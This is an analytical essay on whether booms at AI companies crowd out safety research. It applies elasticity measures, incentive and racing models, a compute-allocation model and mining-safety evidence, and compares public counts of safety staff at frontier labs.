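# Do capability booms crowd out safety research inside AI organizations?

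## What crowding out means and how to test for it

AI companies put most of their people and money into making their systems more capable and selling them. A smaller share goes to preventing harm, which includes research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, tests of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and work on bias and other social harms. When a company grows fast, this safety work may grow too, because there is more money to fund it. It may instead fall behind, because product launches and the training of bigger models need the same engineers and computers. Economists call such displacement crowding out, a term they mostly use for government borrowing that leaves less credit for private firms.

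People who follow the industry disagree about which of the two has happened, and both sides can cite evidence. The main team working on risks to humanity's survival at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has broken up several well-known safety teams, and in August 2026 it denied a newspaper report that it had disbanded another, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, began its advice to OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) with "Rebuild lost safety team capacity". In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) likened the industry's investment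 in safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

In the same year, a company can employ more safety staff than ever, have a smaller fraction of its people on safety than ever, and close a famous safety team. So much of the disagreement is about what to measure, and at least that part can be resolved.

### Level, share and elasticity

Safety effort means the staff, computing power ("compute"), money and leadership time that an organization gives to preventing harm from its AI. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems more able rather than safer. A boom is a period of fast growth in an AI company's revenue, funding, staff or compute. The level of safety effort is its absolute amount, such as 90 people, and its share is that amount as a fraction of the organization's total, such as 3% of staff.

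Something is procyclical if it rises in booms and falls in downturns, and countercyclical if it does the reverse. These words come from macroeconomics. In *When It Rains, It Pours*, a study of 104 countries, Kaminsky, Reinhart and Végh (2005) complained that their colleagues used the terms loosely. They called flows of foreign capital procyclical when the flows rose and fell with national output over the business cycle, countercyclical when the flows moved in the opposite direction to output, and acyclical when there was no systematic relation.

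For safety effort, most of this fits into one number. The elasticity of safety effort, e, is the percentage change in safety effort for each one percent change in the organization's size. If S is safety effort and N is total size, then between two dates

e = (change in ln S) / (change in ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In a boom N grows, and the possibilities look like this:

| Elasticity | Level of safety effort in a boom | Share in a boom |
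|---|---|---|
| e above 1 | grows faster than the company | rises |
| e between 0 and 1 | grows more slowly than the company | falls |
| e below 0 | shrinks | falls |

Safety's share stays constant if e is exactly 1, and its level stays constant if e is exactly 0. Any positive e makes safety work procyclical, so it grows in a boom and shrinks in a slump, and a larger e makes both changes larger. A company with an e of 1.5 that lays off 10% of its staff will lay off nearly 15% of its safety staff.

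If a company grows from 300 people to 3,000 while its safety staff grows from 30 to 90, the level of safety staffing triples but its share of headcount falls from 10% to 3%. The elasticity of safety staff with respect to company size is ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48, which means that safety staff grew by about 39% with each doubling of the company.

The measure uses logarithms because the changes are so large. In ordinary percentages, the safety staff grew by 200% and the company by 900%, a ratio of 0.22. If the same history ran backwards, from 3,000 people down to 300, the ratio of the percentages would be 0.74. With logarithms, the ratio is 0.48 in both directions. Logarithms also make the link between level and share exact: the change in the logarithm of the share equals (e − 1) times the change in ln N. The measure is undefined for a safety staff of zero, which has no logarithm. This is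 less of a problem because a company that dissolves a team often moves its members elsewhere, in which case S has not fallen to zero.

Both sides can cite this company using accurate figures. Its managers will say that they tripled the safety staff and that the boom funded the 60 extra salaries. A critic will answer that the company hired 2,700 people and put only one in 45 of them on safety.

A falling share is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Kaminsky and her co-authors explained why in the case of government spending, which economists had been studying as a fraction of national output. Output rises in good times, so the fraction tends to fall whether the government spends less, the same or somewhat more. Only a fraction that rises or holds steady in good times shows how spending is behaving, which is procyclically. Similarly, the invented company's safety share would have fallen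 whether its safety staff had shrunk to 20, stayed at 30 or grown to 90. Olson's complaint about the small fraction of safety jobs may well be right about priorities, but it leaves open whether growth has helped or hurt. Kaminsky and her co-authors recommended looking at what governments directly control, above all spending, rather than at ratios. For an AI company, that would be the number of people and the amount of compute that managers assign to safety.

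The choice of N matters too. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the vacancies that leading AI companies advertised in early March 2026. Over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Vacancies are not staff, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Still, a company that recruits like this will probably see safety shrink as a share of all employees even if safety's share of researchers stays the same. Suppose the invented company had 200 researchers at the start, including the 30 safety people, and 600 at the end. Safety people are then 15% of researchers at both dates, and the elasticity is exactly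 1 against research staff but 0.48 against total staff. Research staff is the better measure if the worry is that capability research gains at the expense of safety, while total staff is better if the worry is that a research organization is turning into a sales organization.

### What would have happened without the boom

Level, share and elasticity describe a pattern, whereas crowding out is a causal claim. A boom crowds out safety effort when it leaves that effort lower than it would have been without the boom. Judging the claim requires comparing actual effort with that counterfactual level, which nobody can observe.

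Without the boom, the invented company could have developed in several ways. It might have stayed at 300 people with 30 on safety, in which case the boom added 60 safety staff and crowded out nobody. It might have had a patient backer and grown slowly to 600 people with 120 on safety, in which case the boom left it with 30 fewer safety staff. Or it might have run out of money and closed. The observed headcounts and the elasticity of 0.48 are the same in all three cases.

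A negative elasticity would be stronger evidence of crowding out, though not proof. A safety team can shrink during a boom because its leader has fallen out with the chief executive, or because other departments have taken over its work. A team that grows during a boom may still have grown less than it would have without the boom, so crowding out is possible even when the elasticity is positive.

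Safety research might follow the same business cycle as other research. Research and development as a whole is procyclical, and *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) argues that firms concentrate it in booms even when recessions would be the better time. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues) followed French firms from 1993 to 2004 and found that, at firms that could borrow freely, research took a smaller share of total investment in good times. The tighter a firm's credit, the more procyclical the share became. So if a well-funded AI company devotes more people but a smaller fraction of its budget to safety during a boom, it may be doing what well-funded firms do with research of any kind. Some may still think safety ought to be an exception, but the pattern alone is not good evidence that the company is neglecting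 safety in particular.

### Who counts as safety staff

Two kinds of team do this work, and their histories are fairly separate. Safety teams work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue intended goals), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), testing for dangerous capabilities, or safeguards against misuse. Ethics teams, often called "responsible AI" teams, work on fairness, social harm or responsible use. They might check whether a hiring tool penalizes women, or advise on whether to sell face recognition to the police. Several technology companies cut ethics teams during the downturn of 2022 and 2023. The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models, mostly talk about safety teams. Counting only safety teams can therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same years than counting only ethics teams.

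Even within safety, it is unclear whom to count. A reply in the comments under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* said that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for the team's size in 2024, leaving out people who worked on present-day safety or on making models robust against attack. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described how the same team's research now feeds into Google's products, for instance through systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. They added that work on severe risks from new models, most of which the team used to do itself, had spread across a huge number of other teams at Google. A headcount of the original team would miss the people doing that work elsewhere in the company.

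The counts for OpenAI differ much more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online census of the whole field, lists 15 people in technical safety work there and another 10 in governance. Half a year later Olson counted about 200, according to Mentat's second-hand summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI was growing quickly, but its safety staff is very unlikely to have grown thirteenfold in six months, so most of the gap must come from different rules about whom to count. The census included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Its compiler estimated their size from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, called the result an intuitive guess, and conceded that this method could miss large numbers of people who work on safety some of the time.

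Counts can also be too high. The census listed 25 people at one Cambridge institute, but a member there commented under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of advanced AI.

For an elasticity, a consistent definition matters more than a correct one, because leaving out the same fraction of people at both dates doesn't change e. Mixing two sources distorts it a lot. Some sources can't be used to estimate e even if their current counts are careful. The census, for example, lists each organization with its current number of safety staff for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 in 2010, the year it began. Any elasticity calculated from that series would be zero by construction.

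### Booms and downturns since 2012

The present era of AI began in 2012, when a deep neural network (a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units) won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Yearly corporate investment in AI then grew from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $360.7 billion in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These totals cover acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and stock offerings.

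- 2022 to 2023, the technology downturn. Corporate investment in AI fell to $253 billion and then to $201 billion, 44% below the peak. Technology companies shed 153,160 jobs in 2022, about ten times as many as in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech job layoffs in 2022 rose more than 10 times over 2021* (2023). In less than three weeks of January 2023 they announced another 54,101, as Fortune (2023) reported, among them 12,000 at Google and about 10,000 at Microsoft.
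- November 2022 onwards, the generative AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. During 2023 its staff went from 375 to 770, and Anthropic's from 85 to 300, by the count of the news site The Information. Corporate investment recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025, to $582 billion.
- 2026, large revenues and the stock market. OpenAI's sales passed a rate of $40 billion a year by August, while the company prepared for a listing. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the quarter before, and had committed itself to about $800 billion of spending on compute, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in going through its finances. It went public in November. By then it had more than 5,000 employees, and its shares closed the first day at a total value of about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan (2026),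 in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

The downturn and the new boom overlapped by about a year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* shows that total private investment in AI fell in 2023 for the second year running, while investment in generative AI rose sharply. In January 2023, Google was laying off thousands of people while OpenAI was about to double in size.

This makes the period hard to interpret, especially at the big technology companies, which were cutting staff while rushing into generative AI. If one of them closed an ethics team that winter, the elasticity measured against total staff, which was falling, would be positive, and the closure would look like ordinary cost-cutting. But the elasticity would be negative if measured against spending on generative AI, which was rising, and the closure would then look like crowding out. The date alone gives no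 reason to prefer either reading.

### Obstacles to a causal test

Olson's tally covered four companies. Kaminsky and her colleagues had data on 104 countries over more than forty years, including many recessions. The frontier labs have had hardly any downturns to study. Anthropic, founded in 2021, grew from 85 people to more than 5,000 in under four years without one, so nobody can compare its behavior in good times and bad. Nor can anyone separate the effect of growing from the effect of getting older. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, as Nolan notes, so the safety team's share of staff was bound to fall once the company needed lawyers, accountants and a sales force, however sincerely its founders cared about safety.

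There is also no control group. The ideal comparison would be a similar lab that received no boom funding, but without that money it could not have trained the most capable models, so it would no longer be similar. The labs also affect one another. In February 2026, OpenAI hired someone from Anthropic to lead its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A hire like that raises one company's safety effort and lowers the other's without changing the total.

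Causation may also run in the other direction, from safety effort to booms. Anthropic describes its strategy as showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. If customers choose Anthropic because it is careful, then its safety effort has helped produce the boom, and a positive correlation between the two partly reflects those customers' choices.

The hardest problem is probably that risk grows along with revenue. The abilities that make a model worth paying for, such as writing and repairing software, are close to the ones that make it dangerous. In the month when TNW put OpenAI's annual sales rate above $40 billion, the company had just slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. A lab that hires more safety staff in such a year may be reacting to the danger rather than the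 money, and might have hired them for the same model even with less revenue. The rise in safety effort would then make booms seem better for safety than they are.

Growing risk also pulls apart two questions that people tend to run together. Suppose the invented company's models now need five times as much safety work as before. Its tripled safety staff has fallen behind, and the public is worse protected. Yet the boom may have crowded out nothing, if without it the company would have had 30 safety people and the same models to worry about. (Without the boom it would quite possibly not have had those models, which is an argument for slower growth, but a different argument from crowding out.)

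Since no experiment is possible, the best remaining test is to look for the mechanism. If booms fund safety research, safety hiring should pick up some months after a big funding round, and safety researchers should get more compute as new data centers open. If booms crowd it out, there should be cases where managers turned down safety researchers' requests for compute because a product needed the machines, or cut testing short to meet a launch date. Such cases come closer to showing cause than any ratio of headcounts, but they are hard to see from outside, and most of what the public knows about them comes from people who have quit or from the companies themselves.

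## What economic models and other industries predict

When the price of gold rises, a mine has more money to replace worn-out machinery, but it also loses more revenue each time it stops work for safety training. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model of this conflict, and most of the model applies to AI companies.

### The rising cost of delay

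A firm in the model chooses its output q and its safety equipment E so as to maximize

p·q − κ·A(q, T, E) − R·E

p is the price of the firm's product, A is the number of accidents, κ is the firm's cost per accident, T is the amount of safety training, and R is the firm's cost of financing a unit of equipment. Training takes workers off production, so T falls whenever q rises. Equipment requires only money, and R falls when p rises because a profitable firm can borrow on better terms.

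So a higher price has opposing effects on accidents. The firm produces more, which is more dangerous in itself, and trains its workers less, but it also buys more safety equipment. Accidents could rise or fall overall, because theory doesn't determine how large each effect is.

In an AI company, testing a finished model before release resembles the mine's training. If a four-week test delays a product that would bring in $100 million a year, it costs the company about $8 million in sales. For a product that would bring in $40 billion a year, the same test costs about $3 billion. Safety researchers' salaries are more like equipment, since paying them delays nothing. Compute can resemble either training or equipment. At a lab with idle chips, giving some to safety is only an expense, but at a lab that is turning customers away, any chip running a safety experiment could be earning revenue instead.

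### Rewards for measurable work

Employees face a similar conflict over their own time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. These teachers may work harder, but critics expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and good writing.

In the simplest version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the first, with some error, and can't measure the second at all. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output. The employee dislikes risk, and will do some work on either task without a bonus. If the best arrangement has the employee doing some of both, the best bonus is

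α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much working on one task adds to the burden of the other. The employee's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the size of the measurement error.

If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the term with B₂ lowers the bonus. The more the unmeasured work matters, the less the employer should reward the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat wage beats any bonus if the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured task and the employee cares only about total effort, even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

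AI companies can easily measure launches, benchmark scores and revenue, but not disasters that didn't happen. A boom raises the value of capability work (B₁). If the value of safety work (B₂) stays the same, the best bonus rises and employees shift their attention away from safety, even if nobody is short-sighted or careless. But B₂ probably rises too, because more capable models can do more harm, and a well-run company might then want weaker bonuses during a boom than before. Employees who own shares, however, gain from anything that raises the company's valuation, whatever bonus the managers choose.

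Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. That is a decent argument for a separate safety team. Separation doesn't remove the problem entirely, since someone who answers for revenue may still decide how many people and chips the team gets.

### Racing between rivals

Neither of these models includes a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing.

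Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. Against that, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, at

s = μ / (e·n)

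or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two of them take full precautions, but five still produce a 60% chance.

Information about capabilities raises the risk further. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. AI companies publish their benchmark scores at every launch, so they are closer to the informed case.

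This model doesn't include money. A boom could still raise n by funding new competitors, or e by making second place more painful. But it could also raise μ. If differences in funding and compute come to matter much more than the time a team can save by skipping precautions, teams gain little by skipping them. So a boom that puts one lab far ahead should have a different effect from one that funds five labs equally.

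The model is extreme in assuming a single prize, a single finish line and no way to be safer except by going slower. It can't show whether labs have actually loosened their rules under pressure from rivals, which requires evidence of what the labs have done.

### How a boom could help

A rich lab can hire people to study the safety of its models while other people sell them, an option that teams in the racing model don't have. Extra cash is the simplest reason to expect safety effort to rise in a boom, and it should matter most at companies that were short of it.

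Customers may also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank that lets an AI agent move money wants one that doesn't invent account numbers, and the more such customers a lab has, the more it earns from making its models reliable. This incentive probably applies only to harms that fall on the customer. The bank has little reason to pay for testing whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

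Regulation can cover harms to third parties. If a law requires testing before release, a company can't sell a product without testing it, and a boom gives legislators more reason to pass such a law. But the details matter. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

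Visible danger has a strong effect on safety in mining. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied American coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the injuries and deaths avoided, by the usual estimates of the value of a life. Booms may produce more capable models and so more frightening test results, which could have a similar effect on an AI lab even without a disaster.

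Some safety research improves products. The standard example is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method because many human goals are hard to write down as a formula. It also made chatbots far more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. A company will fund such work for commercial reasons, and will fund more of it when it has more customers.

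This last mechanism can increase the amount of work counted as safety work while improving safety less than the increase suggests. A method that makes a model follow instructions better also speeds up development of the next, more capable model. And if managers come to expect commercial results from safety teams, they may favor work that helps products over work that never will.

### Gan's three-way division of compute

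Most of these forces bear on a decision that every lab has to make about its computers. In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, with share x, safety research, with share s, and customers, with share i:

x + s + i = 1

The model covers a period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. Capability F advances at a rate proportional to the square root of the compute spent on capability research, and faster as the AI doing the research improves. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S. The risk per month of permanently losing control of the AI is

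[h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of having an AI of a given ability in use, and it accumulates for as long as the lab stays at that level. The k term is the danger of each step upward, however quickly the lab takes it. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both, and adding about 0.69 to S halves all later risk.

In Gan's baseline, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. These numbers are calibrated rather than observed. Gan assumed the three shares and took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the exercise with 25%.

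A regulator in the model then tries to reduce the risk while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any milestone is delayed. If customers can lose up to 11.5% of their services over the period, the regulator can hold safety's share of compute constant at about 15%. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, and using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%.

In the main result, the best source of extra safety compute depends on how much compute customers could use once the AI is finished. Taking compute from capability research reduces risk by about 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each advance. But it also postpones the finished AI and all the compute that finishing would free. In the baseline, the extra compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute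 after the AI is finished, and from capability research if they could use less.

That threshold is sensitive to assumptions. It can be 43% or 240%, depending on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. At 240%, taking compute from capability research gives up less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. The threshold also exceeds the most compute customers could ever get if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

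The lab in Gan's model obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own, so the model can't forecast what a real company will do in a boom. But it does affect how to interpret a boom. The baseline makes quite a strong assumption, that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not the amount. Under this assumption, a lab that holds safety at 5% while its compute doubles learns no faster than before, even though its elasticity is exactly 1. Gan also considers a version in which the learning that uses compute speeds up as total compute grows. Anyone who thinks the level of safety effort matters more than the share is in effect rejecting the baseline assumption.

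The regulator would also let the ratio of safety compute to customers' compute fall by at least 10% a month when neither is at a limit. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, while serving customers becomes more valuable as models improve. So a falling ratio doesn't prove that a lab neglected safety. But the best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and reaches 5% only halfway through, so a lab that starts at 5% and drifts downward isn't following that plan.

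In this setting, a lab that halves its capability research, from 50% of compute to 25%, finishes only 4.1 months later, because progress depends on the square root of compute and compute keeps growing. The same growth helps rivals. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that starts a year late can repeat the leader's progress step for step with an eighth of its own compute, whereas the leader needed half.

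Gan also tried versions in which safety research advances capability as well. Safety compute then delays progress less and customers lose less, so the regulator could require more of it. Knowing beforehand whether safety research helps capability mattered more to the regulator than knowing how productive it is. Under full redeployment, where customers can use all the compute that finishing frees, a regulator who committed to a fixed plan without knowing either could end up with a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning whether safety research helps capability eliminated that excess risk, but learning whether it is weak didn't reduce the risk at all.

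### Research spending over the business cycle

According to a view that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, firms should do their research in recessions, when the people they take off production would have produced little of value anyway. If this were the only factor, research would rise in recessions and fall in booms.

R&D is procyclical, and the tight credit that Aghion and his co-authors studied is only part of the reason. *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004) points out that the pattern holds even at firms with no apparent trouble borrowing. Barlevy argues that firms are short-sighted about when to do research because part of the benefit goes to others.

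Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested the related idea that firms want to release new products while demand is high and before imitators compete the profits away. They also concluded that research is procyclical, though van Giersbergen, van Garderen and Bun (2018) have questioned that result.

This evidence is only partly encouraging for AI safety. If firms do research during booms to sell the results at the best moment, booms will attract the kind of research that produces something to sell. Training from human feedback fits that description, and work on reliability might too, but studying whether models could deceive their developers mostly doesn't. Capability research and commercially useful safety research could therefore both be strongly procyclical while other safety research hardly responds.

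### Injuries in booms and in cash shortages

The data on physical safety are better. Charles and colleagues matched the world prices of 16 metals between 1983 and 2015 with quarterly records from American mines. These mines mostly produce too little of the world's supply to affect prices, so they don't cause the booms that follow price rises. The main estimates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

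After a 1% rise in the price of its metal, a mine's working hours rose by 0.33% and its injuries per full-time worker by 0.15%. By that estimate, doubling the price raises the injury rate by about 11%. New workers accounted for only part of the increase, since injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months. Future prices had no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

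However, injuries can rise without any cut in safety effort if a higher price makes it worthwhile to mine more dangerous ground. The inspection records come closer to measuring effort. In routine inspections, a 1% higher price was associated with 0.13% more violations of safety rules and 0.05% more violations that inspectors attributed to serious negligence by the mine's operator. So at least some of the extra injuries probably came from less care.

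To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues then looked at the many mines whose owners also mine other metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more money to spend at the gold mine but doesn't raise the cost of stopping work there. When the prices of the other metals rose by 1%, a mine's injury rate fell by 0.021%. The effect was about the same when the company's other mines were in different counties, so the company was probably not just moving workers around. Prices of metals that the company didn't mine made no difference.

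The fall of 0.021% can't be compared directly with the much larger rise of 0.15%, because nobody knows how much of the silver money reached the gold mine. The two results do show that cash and the cost of delay push in opposite directions within the same industry, and that a mine's own boom does more harm than good.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examined how a shortage of cash affects safety, using injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 American workplaces belonging to some 2,250 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt.

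Debt can still go with other troubles, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for outside reasons:

- A tax break in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The result implies 8.7% fewer injuries for each standard deviation of extra cash flow.
- Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due. The result implies 11.9% more injuries for each standard deviation of lost cash flow.
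- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to the non-oil workplaces of oil companies. The result implies 8.4% fewer injuries for each standard deviation gained.

Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that the credit test is the weakest, because injury trends at the affected workplaces already differed from the comparison group's before the crisis. The oil test rests on only 19 companies. Still, tests based on three unrelated events are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also reports that workplaces become more dangerous when a company breaks the terms of its loans and creditors step in and press it to cut costs.

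Booms and cash shortages can both make a workplace less safe. In a boom, managers have the money for safety but can't spare the time, while in a shortage they put off spending whose benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate. Much AI safety research has benefits of that kind. A company that is growing fast and running out of money can have both problems at once.

The mining data suggest that a boom may harm safety more at mines that belong to a larger company. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal raised the injury rate by 0.074% at standalone mines and by 0.164% at mines whose owners had other mines. A mine that can already draw on a larger company's funds gains less from the extra cash, so the cash does less to offset the pressure to produce. The evidence for the difference is borderline, but if the pattern holds for AI, a boom would pose the greatest safety risk at the best-funded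 labs.

Investors can add to the pressure. Charles and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Caskey and Ozel, who found higher injury rates at listed companies that only just met earnings forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. AI companies that go public will also have earnings forecasts to meet.

### Where the predictions differ

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same total headcount, but they differ more in which safety work grows, when, and at which companies.

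| Mechanism | What to expect if it is strong |
|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Companies shorten testing before big launches and refuse safety teams compute when it is scarce. Research that holds up no product suffers less. |
| Rewards for measurable work | Employees with mixed duties drift toward product work. Separate safety teams lose less, and safety work that yields a score does better than work that doesn't. |
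| Racing | Precautions weaken when a rival releases a strong model or a new rival catches up, whatever the company's own finances. |
| Cash | Safety hiring picks up after funding rounds. Cuts come in downturns, mostly at companies short of money. |
| Paying customers | Work on reliability grows with sales to businesses. Work on harms to outsiders doesn't. |
| Regulation | Effort jumps at all the companies a law covers, around the dates it sets. |
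| Visible danger | Effort rises after an accident or an alarming test result, even at companies that aren't growing. |
| Safety research that improves products | Safety researchers move into product groups, and work with no commercial use falls behind. |

A downturn is the best test of whether safety research is held back mainly by a lack of money or by pressure to avoid delays. If the main obstacle is delay, safety teams should find it easier to get time and computing power in a slump. If it is money, they should be among the first to lose their jobs. The slump of 2022 and 2023 is a poor test because generative AI was booming in the middle of it.

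The sister mines suggest another test. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. When advertising revenue rises for reasons unrelated to AI, the company has more cash for the lab, but the cost of delaying a model stays the same. If safety hiring rose and fell with advertising revenue, that would be evidence for the cash mechanism. If testing got shorter as sales of AI products rose, that would be evidence for the cost of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large older business, so their money and the pressure to ship mostly rise together.

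## How many people work on safety

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had more than 11,000 employees. Mentat reports Olson's rough estimate that about 373 of them, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety.

### What Olson counted

Mentat reports roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but doesn't make clear whether both figures come from Olson. If they do, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous web article, says OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, so about 4.4% of them would have worked on safety.

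Mentat describes Bloomberg's method for counting safety staff as undisclosed, and points out that "safety" could mean alignment research, policy, red-teaming (attacking a company's own models to find their weaknesses) or trust and safety (mostly stopping users from abusing a product). Alignment research alone is unlikely to account for 200 people at OpenAI, so the count probably includes some of the other kinds of work.

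Total headcounts aren't directly comparable across labs either. Google's existing sales organization sells Google DeepMind's models, as Denain and Hutcheson note, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own salespeople. This makes Google DeepMind's safety share look larger than it would if the lab had to sell its own products. Estimates of Anthropic's size also differ. Olson put it at roughly 2,000 employees in a February 2026 column, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), but Intelligibberish gave about 1,500 a month later.

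None of this weakens Olson's main point much, because even if the count missed half of all safety staff, the true share would still be under 7%.

The effect of a boom is another matter, because a count at a single date is compatible with any history. Suppose the four companies had 3,000 employees a few years earlier. The elasticity of safety staff then depends entirely on how many of the 3,000 worked on safety:

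| Safety staff then | Share then | Share in March 2026 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 3.4% | 1.4 |
| 150 | 5% | 3.4% | 0.7 |
| 400 | 13% | 3.4% | −0.05 |

Comparing the four companies doesn't solve this problem. Four are too few to show whether faster growth leads to a smaller safety share, as one might expect if booms crowd out safety. The size of xAI's safety staff, two or three people, also probably has more to do with what its managers want than with how fast the company has grown.

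### Counts at other dates

The other public counts follow different rules, and hardly any of them cover the same company twice.

| Company | Date | Safety staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50, in one team | *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 technical, 10 governance | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
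| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 technical | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 technical, 10 governance | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 200 | Mentat |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Mentat |

The two sets of counts rank the companies differently. In the 2025 census, Anthropic has the most technical safety staff and OpenAI the fewest, while in the 2026 figures OpenAI has more than half of the four companies' total. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than Google DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people started to leave. These guesses agree with the census. I think the rankings differ because narrow definitions favor Anthropic and broad ones favor OpenAI.

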